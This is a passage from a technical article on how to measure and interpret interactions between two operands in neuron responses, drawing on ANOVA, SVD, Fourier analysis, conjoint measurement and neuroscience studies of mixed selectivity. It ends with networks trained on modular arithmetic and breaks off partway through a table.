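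ReLU replaces the negative half of the wave with zeros, which adds waves at higher frequencies. These also have k = l, since the response still depends only on a + b, but each needs two more products. The two largest products account for 86% of the interaction's variance and the next two for nearly all the rest, so a rank of 6 overstates the unit's complexity.

Rank also limits what a single neuron can compute from separate operands. If both weighted inputs of a gated neuron are additive, and the gate's input is large enough for Swish to leave it almost unchanged, the activation is approximately (f₁(a) + g₁(b)) × (f₂(a) + g₂(b)). Only f₁(a)g₂(b) and f₂(a)g₁(b) mix the operands, so the interaction has a rank of at most 2, which is just enough for one wave in the sum. For example, (cos α + sin β)(cos β − sin α) equals cos(α + β) plus a wave in a alone and a wave in b alone. Adding a constant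 to the gate to keep its input positive would add only single-operand terms.

### Choosing a decomposition

The choice between the SVD and a Fourier decomposition depends mainly on whether the operand values have an order. Reordering the rows or columns of a grid reorders the entries of the singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged. The SVD therefore suits words, names or crop varieties, which have no natural order.

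For the same reason, patterns that differ only in the order of their rows or columns have the same singular values. Of the two earlier three-by-three units, one is on when the operands are equal and the other when their sum is a multiple of three, and both have three singular values of 1. The Fourier transform distinguishes them, because the first unit's interaction lies on the modes for a − b and the second's on the modes for a + b.

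The Fourier transform treats a grid from 0 to 99 as a cycle in which 99 and 0 are neighbours, but ordinary numbers don't wrap around. A response that rises with a therefore has a sudden drop between 99 and 0, and it takes many frequencies to represent. A wave whose period doesn't fit a whole number of times into the range also spreads over several modes, including some on the axes. Dependence on the ordinary sum can be hard to recognise too, because some of the interaction lies outside the modes with k = l. For example, a unit that is on for sums between 80 and 90 is on at 85 but off at 185, although the two sums are equal modulo 100.

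For such operands, it is safer to centre the grid, apply the SVD and plot each factor against the operand. Mandel interpreted his alcohol data this way. The concentration factor of the leading product changed steadily in one direction, while the next product's concentration factor had a turning point and was close to a quadratic function of the first. The two factors were orthogonal but not independent influences, so a rank of 2 need not mean that there are two separate mechanisms.

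### How many products are real?

In measured data, the rank is almost always as high as the grid allows, because noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore ask how many products stand out from the noise. Mandel simulated 625 tables of pure noise for each of many sizes. In 10 by 10 tables, the three largest products accounted for 34.6%, 23.8% and 16.6% of the interaction on average. On a grid of that size, then, three products that explain three quarters of the interaction are not evidence of a simple pattern. In 100 by 20 tables, the largest product accounted for 10.2%, and for a 100 by 100 grid, a standard approximation for large random matrices gives about 4%.

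Repeated measurements, where available, provide a rule for how many products to keep. *Adaptation of faba bean cultivars across Norwegian environments* uses them to estimate how much of the interaction sum of squares is noise, then keeps enough products to account for the rest. A network has no such noise, but varying the wording of the prompt can serve a similar purpose, because a product whose factors persist across wordings is less likely to be an artifact of one wording.

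Gaps in the grid can also raise the rank. The SVD and the Fourier transform both need a value in every cell, and filling a missing corner with zeros creates a sharp edge that takes many products or waves to reproduce.

Keeping only the largest products approximates smooth patterns well and narrow ones badly. A unit that outputs 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise follows a simple rule, but its 100 by 100 grid has 100 equal singular values, so the best approximation with ten products captures only 10% of the sum of squares.

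## When does a unit count as conjunctive?

A conjunctive unit responds to a combination of operand values in a way that its responses to the separate values do not explain. Researchers test for this in at least five ways. They may accept any nonzero interaction term, require the interaction share to exceed a threshold, or require the unit to fire only when each operand meets its own condition. They may also look for an interaction in the pre-activation, or for one that no monotone rescaling of the response can remove. (A monotone rescaling never reverses the order of two responses.) These tests disagree even about a unit that computes the logical AND of two bits.

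### Any interaction at all

Neuroscientists sort neurons by how they respond to two variables, such as the object an animal sees and the task it is doing. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to both, and its response is the sum of a separate response to each. Any other neuron that responds to both has nonlinear mixed selectivity. On an operand grid, a pure unit has the form f(a) or g(b), a linear mixed unit has the form f(a) + g(b), and a nonlinear mixed unit has a nonzero interaction term. "Linear" refers only to the addition, so f and g can have any shape.

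Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, define nonlinear mixed selectivity as an interaction effect of the kind an ANOVA detects. A familiar example is a cell that responds to exactly one combination of features, but they stress that the concept also covers neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that respond to seemingly random combinations of objects and tasks. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, treat "conjunctive coding" as another name for nonlinear mixed selectivity. In this usage, a unit can count as conjunctive even if it doesn't need one particular combination of features to respond.

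The definition is this broad because of what other neurons can compute from the responses. Suppose a downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and should be on when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. A unit that follows a and a unit that follows b are not enough, because every weighted sum of their responses is additive. Adding one AND unit solves the problem, since a + b − 2 × AND(a, b) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four pairs. Any other unit with a nonzero four-point contrast would also work in place of the AND unit, but a smaller contrast requires a larger weight, which amplifies any noise in the unit's response more.

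The drawback of this test is that almost every unit in a nonlinear network passes it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in a simulated network had a significant interaction between choice and task phase. In a noiseless network, a ReLU unit with an additive pre-activation fails the test only if it is always on, is always off or depends on only one operand.

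A unit is pure only with respect to the variables in the experiment. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested enough. Likewise, a unit whose grid has only horizontal stripes could respond to combinations of the first operand and the operator, but a grid of additions alone can't show this.

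### The size and pattern of the interaction

Requiring a minimum interaction share excludes the many units with negligible interactions, but no minimum is generally correct. A high minimum excludes some units that multiply their operands, such as the perfect multiplier described earlier, whose share was only 0.5% because its factors had large means. The share also doesn't distinguish between response patterns such as AND, which is on when both bits are 1, and OR, which is on when at least one is, since both have a share of one third.

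The criterion closest to the ordinary meaning of "conjunction" is that the unit fires only when both operand conditions hold, which includes AND but excludes OR. In a heatmap, a unit that meets this criterion has a block or a lattice of spots, with no activity along the rest of the rows and columns. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires only when both numbers are even. It doesn't fire when both numbers are odd, although their sum is also even, so it isn't a detector of even sums.

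To call a unit conjunctive, the researcher has to choose the conditions and decide what counts as firing. A ReLU unit's exact zeros give a natural boundary. A gated neuron is rarely at exactly zero, and a strongly negative activation affects the rest of the network as much as a positive one does, so the definition of firing has to include both signs and needs a cutoff.

### A threshold on a sum or a conjunction?

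When a and b are each 0 or 1, the earlier unit ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, even though its pre-activations (−1, 0, 0 and 1) are additive in a and b. Its interaction share is one third when all four pairs are equally common, but it changes with the frequencies of the operand values.

The argument for calling this unit a conjunction detector rests on its activation, which is all it passes on to the rest of the network. The MLP adds the unit's output vector to x only when both bits are 1, so if a is 0, changing b doesn't change what the unit passes on. A downstream neuron can also use the unit to compute exclusive-or, which it can't do from the two bits alone. A unit that actually multiplied a by b would give the same four activations, so nothing downstream could respond differently to the two units on these inputs.

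The argument for calling it a threshold on a sum is that increasing a by 1 changes the pre-activation as much as increasing b by 1, so a large enough a can replace b. If a can also be 2, then a = 2 and b = 0 give a pre-activation of 1 and the unit fires, while a multiplier would stay off. The unit seemed to require b = 1 only because a couldn't exceed 1. With the same weights but a constant of 0 instead of −1, the four original activations would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are additive.

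The unit can be correctly described as an AND or as a threshold on a sum, but the two descriptions support different claims. The AND description supports the claim that the network has a signal for a and b both being 1, which is a claim about the unit's output. It doesn't show that the unit multiplies the operands or that an earlier layer had already combined them, and here neither is true. The AND description holds beyond the tested grid only if one operand can never make up for the other. If the operands are words or number tokens, there may be no token whose contribution is large enough to do this. In that case the unit requires both conditions on every input it can receive, and "conjunctive" is a fair description even though the mechanism is a threshold.

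Researchers can determine how the interaction arises by also recording the pre-activation. If the pre-activation's interaction share is zero and the activation's share is one third, the threshold created the interaction. If the pre-activation already has an interaction, the operands were combined before the unit. An earlier MLP, an attention head or the rescaling of x may have combined them, and the unit may only be passing the combination on.

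### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is on when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Its responses are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every row and column has a mean of ½. It therefore has no main effects, and its interaction share is 1.

Unlike AND, XOR is not a monotone function of any additive response. Suppose it were an increasing function of s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). Then (0, 1) and (1, 0), where XOR is on, would both have a higher s than (0, 0) and (1, 1), where it is off, so s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) would be greater than s(0, 0) + s(1, 1). But these sums are equal, as in the parallelogram constraint. A decreasing function fails in the same way, with the inequality reversed. XOR does depend only on a + b, but it rises when the sum goes from 0 to 1 and falls when the sum goes from 1 to 2.

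Because ReLU is monotone, a ReLU unit with the XOR pattern must have an interaction in its pre-activation. XOR therefore passes every test except the one that requires both operand conditions to hold. It is the clearest example of an interaction but a poor example of a conjunction, since it is off when both bits are 1.

Some neurons in the brain have a similar pattern. Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (*Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, 2021) trained two monkeys to watch two moving-dot displays in turn and release a lever if both belonged to the same learned category. A neuron that is on for matches and off for nonmatches has the XOR pattern with on and off swapped. The researchers found neurons that responded more strongly to matches in the prefrontal cortex and in two parietal areas.

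In the parietal cortex's medial intraparietal area, the activity of these neurons mainly reflected the hand movement. On nonmatch trials, a second test display always matched the first stimulus, so the monkeys released the lever later in the trial. The match-preferring neurons in this area had nearly the same activity before that release as before a release on a match trial. Those in the prefrontal cortex were more active before releases on match trials than before the later releases on nonmatch trials. If responses were recorded while the monkeys decided, a grid of the two categories could show a strong interaction in both areas, but in the medial intraparietal area the interaction would mostly reflect the movement that followed from the comparison.

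### Removable interactions

Psychologists ran into the problem of the rectified sum much earlier, in studies of memory. They measure how often people recall a word, but they want to know how much information is in memory, which may not be proportional to recall. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers an experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Depending on how recall relates to stored information, the information could be fading faster in that condition, more slowly in that condition, or equally fast in both.

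*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example credited to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The initial speed and the increase add if the response is speed, but they interact if the response is travel time. An interaction is "removable" if it disappears under some strictly monotone rescaling of the response, which keeps different values different.

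A product of positive factors always has a removable interaction, because its logarithm is a sum. In a two-by-two table, an interaction is not removable if one variable's effect changes direction depending on the other variable. Wagenmakers and colleagues counted 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. The rest were removable or borderline.

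AND is on that border. Three of its responses are equal and the fourth is different. Any strictly monotone rescaling preserves this pattern, so the contrast can't become zero. Loftus therefore counts such patterns, in which one variable has no effect at one level of the other, as interpretable. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer to call them "borderline nonremovable", partly because a test that is too hard or too easy can hide a small effect. In a ReLU unit, there is certainly a hidden effect, because the pre-activations −1 and 0 differ but ReLU turns both into 0.

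The strict definition can classify two units differently even when they do almost the same thing. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is close to ReLU but never completely flat. Applied to the same pre-activations, it gives about 0.31, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.31, with a contrast of 0.24. Inverting softplus restores the additive sum, so its interaction is removable under the strict definition, while ReLU's is not. For neurons, it makes more sense to ask whether the response is a monotone function of some additive response, with flat stretches allowed. By that standard, the interactions in both the ReLU and softplus units are removable, and the one in XOR is not.

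On a two-by-two grid, a monotone function of a sum has an interaction share of at most one third. Let A and B be the average changes in the response when a and b go from 0 to 1, and let I be half the four-point contrast. The effect of a is then A + I when b is 1 and A − I when b is 0. In a monotone function of a sum, these two effects can't have opposite signs, so I is no larger than A in absolute size, and by the same argument no larger than B. The interaction share, I² / (A² + B² + I²), is therefore at most one third. AND reaches this limit because A, B and I are equal. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia Marques and colleagues, 2014) reaches the related conclusion that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two ANOVA is always uninterpretable.

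An interaction share above one third on a two-by-two grid rules out a threshold on a sum. A smaller share neither confirms nor rules out such a threshold, because an interaction that reverses one operand's effect can have a small share when the other operand has a large main effect. The one-third limit doesn't apply to larger grids.

### Conjoint measurement

The general theory, additive conjoint measurement, goes back to a 1964 paper by Duncan Luce and John Tukey. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* explains how it differs from ANOVA. ANOVA tests whether the response itself is a sum of row and column effects, while conjoint measurement tests whether some monotone transformation of the response is, so it uses only the order of the responses.

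If a transformation to a sum exists, the rows must have the same order in every column, and the columns the same order in every row. For a two-by-two grid this is enough, but three rows and three columns bring a further condition, called double cancellation. Loftus illustrates it with two grids of made-up recall probabilities, the first of which is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
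| Row 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Row 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Row 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Suppose the order of the cells comes from adding row values f₁, f₂, f₃ to column values g₁, g₂, g₃. Because 0.70 is greater than 0.65, f₃ + g₂ must be greater than f₂ + g₃. Because 0.45 is greater than 0.35, f₂ + g₁ must be greater than f₁ + g₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f₂ and g₂ gives f₃ + g₁ > f₁ + g₃, so the cell in row 3, column 1 must exceed the cell in row 1, column 3, and it does (0.50 > 0.40). Row values of 0, 4 and 6 and column values of 0, 2 and 3 reproduce the order of all nine cells, so the interaction is removable.

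In Loftus's second grid, the 0.40 becomes 0.55 and the other values stay the same. The rows and columns keep their order, but 0.50 is now less than 0.55, so no monotone rescaling can make the grid additive. Plots of both grids would show nonparallel lines that don't cross, and few people could tell by eye that only one of the interactions is removable.

A 100 by 100 grid has about 26 billion choices of three rows and three columns, and larger grids have further conditions. It is easier to search directly for 100 row values and 100 column values whose sums have the right order. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

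Psychologists have to work hard to find out which scale is right. In experiments by Birnbaum (1974), people judged how likable hypothetical persons were from pairs of adjectives. The effect of one adjective depended on the other, but a monotone rescaling could have removed this interaction. Birnbaum then asked people to judge how much two such persons differed in likableness. No additive model fit the order of these judgments, which indicated that the interaction was real.

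Researchers can record the pre-activation in an artificial network, so they don't need to infer the hidden scale. The rest of the network receives the exact activation value, so the activation scale isn't arbitrary either, and a removable interaction can still have real effects downstream. Removability only means that a monotone function of separate operand responses, such as a threshold on their sum, could have produced the interaction.

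### Multiplication inside a gated neuron

A gated neuron multiplies two weighted inputs, the gate's input p and the up projection q, so it can create an interaction between the operands even if p and q are both additive. When p is positive and fairly large, the activation is close to p × q, so increasing either one by 1 changes the activation by about the value of the other. If p depends on the first operand and q on the second, each operand determines how strongly the other affects the activation.

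*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives this approximation and reports that a neuron's gate and up weight vectors are roughly orthogonal in the models it surveys. Orthogonal vectors measure different directions in x, so one can pick up the first operand and the other the second. Orthogonality doesn't prove that they do, because the information about one operand may lie along several directions. Feucht and colleagues found some neurons that divide the operands this way and others whose gate and up projections both respond to both operands.

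The product can even compute XOR in one step. If the gate's weighted input is a + b and the up projection is 2 − a − b, the activations for the bit pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.73, 0.73 and 0. This is because Swish(1) is about 0.73 and one of the two factors is zero when the bits are equal. An ordinary ReLU unit with an additive pre-activation cannot do this.

Requiring an interaction in the weighted inputs is too strict for gated neurons because it would exclude a neuron that multiplies two separate operand signals. Researchers need to compare the grids of the gate, the up projection and the activation. If the gate and up projection are additive and the activation isn't, the interaction arose inside the neuron. It may come from the gate's soft threshold rather than from multiplication, since a neuron with a constant up projection only applies that threshold to a sum.

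Whether the product's interaction is removable depends on the signs of the factors. If neither factor is ever negative, the product is a monotone function of a sum. If one factor takes both signs and the other varies, the effect of the second factor changes direction, and no monotone rescaling can remove the interaction. A gated neuron's up projection can take both signs. Because a biological neuron's firing rate can't be negative, the interaction in an exact product of a visual response and a nonnegative gain is always removable. Vaccari and colleagues suggest that such "gain fields", in which eye position multiplies a neuron's visual response, belong to nonlinear mixed selectivity.

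The following table compares these cases when all four operand pairs are equally common. Every response except the sum is nonlinear mixed.

| Response | y₀₀, y₀₁, y₁₀, y₁₁ | Interaction share | On only when both bits are 1 | Monotone function of a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0% | No | Yes |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 33% | No | Yes |
| Positive product | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 7% | No | Yes |
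| Product with a sign change | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 50% | No | No |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 100% | No | No |

### Sum-tuned units

A sum-tuned unit can interact strongly and still follow a single quantity. The earlier unit with the response cos(2π(a + b)/10) has an interaction share of 100% on a ten-by-ten grid of a and b. Arranging the same 100 activations by a and the last digit of a + b gives a grid where each combination occurs exactly once and the activation depends only on the last digit. On this grid, the same unit has an interaction share of zero and counts as pure.

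Vaccari and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in neuroscience. Researchers tend to call a neuron selective if it encodes an animal's position, even though position consists of an x and a y coordinate. They tend to call it mixed if it encodes a combination of position and context. The label depends partly on whether researchers regard the combination as one natural variable. The review calls for formal definitions.

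For arithmetic, the choice of variables depends on the question. The network receives the operands, so a large interaction on the operand grid is evidence that it has combined them, but not that the unit detects a particular pair. A unit that peaks when the sum is 9 responds equally to 2 + 7 and 4 + 5, and no particular value of a is necessary for it to fire, so "tuned to the sum" describes it more accurately than "conjunctive". If the response only rises with the sum, as in a unit that switches on above 150, a threshold on an additive pre-activation is enough to explain it. If the unit peaks at an intermediate sum and is off at smaller and larger sums, the explanation requires either an interaction in the pre-activation or a neuron that multiplies.

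### Units that fire for a single pair

A threshold on a sum can produce a unit that is on for only one pair out of 10,000, even though such a unit seems as conjunctive as a unit can be. If f(a) is 1 for the preferred first operand and 0 otherwise, and g(b) does the same for the second, then ReLU(f(a) + g(b) − 1) is on for that pair alone. This is AND again, but its interaction share on a 100 by 100 grid is 99/101, or 98%, which is much higher than before because each condition holds for only one value in a hundred.

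Such units can still provide the parts of a computation that none of them could perform alone. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on mice that chose left or right for a reward whose direction was the XOR of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some neurons responded to only one combination of cues, and together they represented the reward direction accurately with relatively few cells. In the simplest case, one unit responds to the pair (0, 1) and another to (1, 0), and their sum is XOR. Each of these units could be a threshold on a sum, but XOR could not.

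The pair's position on the grid matters too. With operands from 0 to 99, a unit that fires only for 99 + 99 may detect that pair, or it may respond to any sum of 198 or more, since no other pair on the grid reaches 198. A larger grid would distinguish the two, because a unit with a threshold on the sum would also fire for 98 + 100.

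## How common are interactive responses in brains?

Neuroscientists also record response grids, but they vary two features of an experiment, such as the location of a stimulus and the size of a reward, instead of two numbers. A biological neuron responds a little differently each time, so they repeat each combination over several trials and usually apply an F-test to the interaction. The share of tested cells with a significant interaction ranges from about what chance would produce to more than a quarter.

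### Why mixing matters to a readout

Much of the interest in interactive responses goes back to a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, which Vaccari and colleagues credit with the term "mixed selectivity". Rigotti's group analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects, and found that single neurons responded to varied and seemingly disordered mixtures of the task's variables. Even after the researchers removed each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still infer that aspect from the population's joint activity, because removing a main effect leaves the interactions in place.

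They argued that nonlinear mixing increases the number of functions a readout neuron can compute. The earlier XOR example is the smallest case. With two variables of four values each, there are 16 conditions and 65,536 ways to divide them into those where the readout fires and those where it doesn't. Any number of additive neurons can supply at most seven independent patterns over the 16 conditions: a constant, three for the first variable and three for the second. A readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can produce every division only if it has 16 independent patterns, so the other nine have to come from interactions. The interactions must also differ between neurons, because identical neurons together supply only one pattern.

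The dimensionality of the population's activity is the number of independent patterns in it. In Rigotti's data, dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors. This links dimensionality to performance, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the collapse and the error.

Johnston and colleagues argue that mixing also helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. They write that brain areas almost always mix features nonlinearly "to some degree", but tests on single neurons often find few clear cases.

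### Low counts in monkeys

*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared two brain areas in the same task. Two monkeys saw a white square, remembered its location for three seconds and then saw a second square. If the locations matched, the monkeys had to keep looking at the centre. Otherwise, they had to look at the second square. The grid crossed nine locations with two presentations, first and second, using only trials where the locations matched. A neuron counted as nonlinear mixed if the interaction between location and presentation was significant at the 5% level. This criterion was met by 35 of 404 neurons (8.7%) in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 29 of 654 (4.4%) in the posterior parietal cortex.

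If no neurons had an interaction, a 5% test would still label about 20 of the prefrontal and 33 of the parietal neurons as interactive. The parietal count is therefore no higher than chance, and more than half of the 35 prefrontal neurons labeled interactive could be false positives. The average F-ratio for the interaction, which is about 1 when there is no interaction, was 1.04 in the prefrontal sample and 0.88 in the parietal sample. The difference between the areas is better supported than either count. It remained when Dang and colleagues resampled the neurons so that both areas were equally selective for the single variables.

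Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, found even less interaction. Two monkeys saw one cue for a location they had to remember and another for the size of the reward. The interaction's average F-ratio never rose above its level before either cue appeared, when there was nothing to combine. This is evidence against strong interactions in most of the neurons, though an average could hide a few that interact strongly. Neurons that were more selective for location also tended to be more selective for reward when the second cue appeared, so the researchers concluded that most neurons that respond to both combine them linearly. Vaccari and colleagues, by contrast, write that linear mixing appears only marginally in recordings.

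In the amygdala, an area involved in emotion and social perception, the number of neurons counted as interactive depends heavily on the definition. Putnam and Gothard (2019), in *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, showed two monkeys videos of three unfamiliar monkeys and three objects. Within each category, one item was paired with no juice, one with three drops and one with eight, giving a grid of two categories by three rewards. Of 308 neurons, 11 had a significant interaction and no significant main effect, and another 51 had a significant interaction and at least one significant main effect. Putnam and Gothard call only the 11 "mixed" and conclude that such neurons are relatively rare (3.6%). Under Dang and colleagues' definition, all 62 would count (20.1%). Putnam and Gothard also tested whether adding an interaction term improved a regression model, and it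 did for 66 neurons.

Each cell of this grid also contained only one monkey or object per session, so a neuron that responded selectively to one monkey would show an interaction between category and reward even if reward had no effect on its response. For this reason, Putnam and Gothard call the 66 neurons identity-selective.

### Clearer cases in bats and mice

In *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding*, Sarel, Palgi and colleagues (2022) recorded from the hippocampus of bats flying towards each other in a 135-metre tunnel. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in certain places. The researchers mapped each cell's firing against the bat's position and its distance from the other bat, then used the SVD to test whether each map was the product of a position curve and a distance curve. Of the 262 maps from distance-tuned cells, 73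 (27.9%) differed significantly from such a product. The two flight directions were counted separately, so one cell could contribute two maps.

In some cells, the other bat's approach raised firing in one place field and lowered it in another. Across 170 pairs of place fields, each pair from a single cell, the correlations between the two fields' distance curves were spread widely around zero. In simulations, populations with less separable maps gave more accurate estimates of the distance between the bats, or the same accuracy with fewer neurons.

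The mouse navigation study in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* used the smallest possible grid, two remembered cues by two visible ones. The researchers classified a cell as mixed if its activity carried substantial information about both cues, even if the interaction between them was not significant. About 640 of some 8,400 cells (8%) in three areas at the back of the cortex met this criterion. On average, these cells were about six times as active for their preferred combination as for the others.

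The article also reports a nonlinearity index, which is the absolute four-point contrast divided by the sum of the four responses. A cell with responses 1, 1, 1 and 6 has an index of 5/9, or 0.56, which is within the range of the article's averages for mixed cells in trained mice (0.54 to 0.59). The interaction share of this cell is one third. A neuron that applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs can produce that share, so even a sixfold preference doesn't require the neuron to multiply its inputs.

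### Learning and errors

Training appears to create some of these interactions. The mouse study also included untrained mice that ran through the same maze but never had to choose a direction. Only about 2.5% of the untrained mice's cells were mixed, and those had an average nonlinearity index of 0.27. Shuffled data gave about 0.20 rather than zero because the index is an absolute value, so noise doesn't cancel out. The untrained mice saw the same cues as the trained mice, so visual responses alone are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

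Dang and colleagues found a smaller change within single sessions, as the monkeys learned where the nonmatching squares appeared that day. The average interaction F-ratio in the prefrontal cortex rose from 0.99 to 1.15. Each estimate used three trials per location, so the rise isn't due to an increase in the number of trials.

Interactions may therefore be more common when a task requires the animal to combine the variables. The mice could find the reward only by combining two cues, whereas the monkeys in the study by Cavanagh and colleagues could respond correctly without considering the reward size. Dang and colleagues also tested for interactions between location and whether the monkey had received a reward, and found them at close to the false-positive rate. But the studies also differ in species, brain area and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task.

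Evidence from error trials is mixed. In the mice's retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation and spatial memory, the average cell carried 86% less information about the correct direction on error trials, similar to the collapse that Rigotti's group reported. Dang and colleagues found no drop in the prefrontal F-ratio, which was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. But a ratio near 1 on correct trials means there was little interaction to lose, and they acknowledge that the small number of interacting neurons may have hidden a decline.

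### More trials, more interactions

| Study | Variables crossed | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, prefrontal | Location × presentation | Significant interaction | 35 of 404 (8.7%) |
| Dang and colleagues, parietal | Location × presentation | Significant interaction | 29 of 654 (4.4%) |
| Cavanagh and colleagues | Location × reward size | Average interaction F-ratio | No rise above baseline |
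| Putnam and Gothard | Category × reward size | Interaction, no main effect | 11 of 308 (3.6%) |
| Putnam and Gothard | Category × reward size | Any significant interaction | 62 of 308 (20.1%) |
| Sarel and colleagues | Position × distance | Map is not a single product | 73 of 262 (27.9%) |
| *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* | Remembered cue × visible cue | Information about both cues | About 640 of 8,400 (8%) |

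These percentages measure different things, even where the criterion is a significant interaction, because a test can detect interactions in more neurons when there are more trials. On a two-by-two grid with n trials per cell, the estimated four-point contrast has a standard error of 2σ/√n, where σ is the trial-to-trial standard deviation of the response. Suppose every neuron in an area has a true contrast equal to σ. A 5% test would detect the interaction in about 23% of these same neurons with six trials per cell, 52% with 16 trials and 94% with 50 trials.

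With enough trials, the proportion of neurons that pass the test approaches the proportion that have any interaction, however small. This may be why nearly all the neurons passed in the simulated network of *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*. Johnston and colleagues could also be right that weak mixing is almost everywhere, even though most recorded neurons fail the test. The count of neurons with an interaction but no main effect can fall as trials are added, because more trials also reveal weak main effects. Some of Putnam and Gothard's 11 neurons might then join the 51.

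The definition of a trial matters too. Dang and colleagues required at least six match trials at each location. Putnam and Gothard treated each look at a video as an independent observation, though a monkey could look back and forth several times during one five-second presentation. If the responses to successive looks are correlated, there are fewer independent observations than the test assumes, so the test will produce too many significant results.

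Noise inflates the interaction share when there are few trials, so reporting the share instead of a count doesn't solve the problem by itself. A nine-by-two grid has 17 degrees of freedom after subtracting the mean, and eight of them belong to the interaction. A neuron that responded to neither variable would have an average interaction share of 8/17, or 47%, from noise alone. Researchers can estimate the noise from repeated trials and subtract its expected contribution from each variance before computing the share. They can also use equal numbers of trials when comparing conditions, as Dang and colleagues did for correct and error trials.

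### Coarse grids and different null hypotheses

A coarse grid can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a neuron tested on a four-by-four grid fires only when the two values are both even or both odd, which gives an interaction share of 100%. If the researcher merges neighbouring values to make a two-by-two grid, each new square averages two active and two inactive combinations. All four averages are equal, so the neuron appears to respond to neither variable. Similarly, for the bat cells with opposite responses in two place fields, a grid that merged the two places could show no effect of distance.

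Finer grids need more trials. Cavanagh and colleagues used 24 locations and five reward sizes, which make 120 combinations. Running each combination six times would take 720 trials. For some analyses, they merged the locations into eight.

The bat study's 27.9% also comes from a test with a different null hypothesis, because the SVD test checks whether a map is a product rather than a sum. A cell that fires only in one part of the tunnel, and only when the other bat is near, would show a strong interaction in an ANOVA but count as separable in the SVD test. With precise enough data, a purely additive cell could show no interaction in the ANOVA but count as non-separable in the SVD test.

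An ANOVA would probably have found interactions in more than 27.9% of the bat maps. Sarel and colleagues report that 301 of 611 place fields (49.3%) changed their firing with the distance to the other bat. A cell that responds to distance inside a place field but doesn't fire outside it can't be additive.

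## What do networks trained on modular arithmetic show?

Small networks trained to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p, are the cleanest test case for operand grids. There are only p² possible inputs, so the grid covers them all. The operands are cyclic, so the grid's Fourier modes fit them exactly.

The task also requires an interaction, because a unit that depends only on (a + b) mod p has an interaction share of 100% on the full grid. The operands enter the network separately, so some part of the network must create this interaction. The networks are small enough for researchers to identify that part.

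### Two early accounts

The first two studies date from January 2023. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 12,769 operand pairs for p = 113. The network quickly memorised these pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the rest. The study was designed to explain this delayed generalisation, which researchers call "grokking".

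Nanda and colleagues plotted one neuron's activation over the full grid and found a repeating pattern with frequency 42. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and most neurons used only one. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied a simpler network whose hidden units square their pre-activations. He gave a formula for weights that solve the task and showed that training produces nearly the same weights. Every step of this network's computation can be worked out exactly.

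### From an additive input to a wave in the sum

Let w = 2πk/p, where k is the unit's frequency. The unit's pre-activation is

z(a, b) = cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t)

The phases s and t determine where the two waves peak. The pre-activation is additive, so its interaction share is zero. Squaring it gives a term for each operand and a product:

z² = cos²(wa + s) + cos²(wb + t) + 2cos(wa + s)cos(wb + t)

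Two identities, cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x and 2cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), turn this into a constant and four waves:

z² = 1 + ½cos(2wa + 2s) + ½cos(2wb + 2t) + cos(w(a + b) + s + t) + cos(w(a − b) + s − t)

A cosine wave with amplitude A has variance A²/2 if its angle is spread evenly around the circle. If p is odd, this holds for all four waves on the full grid, whatever s and t are.

| Wave in | Amplitude | Variance | Share of the total |
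|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | 1/8 | 10% |
| b | ½ | 1/8 | 10% |
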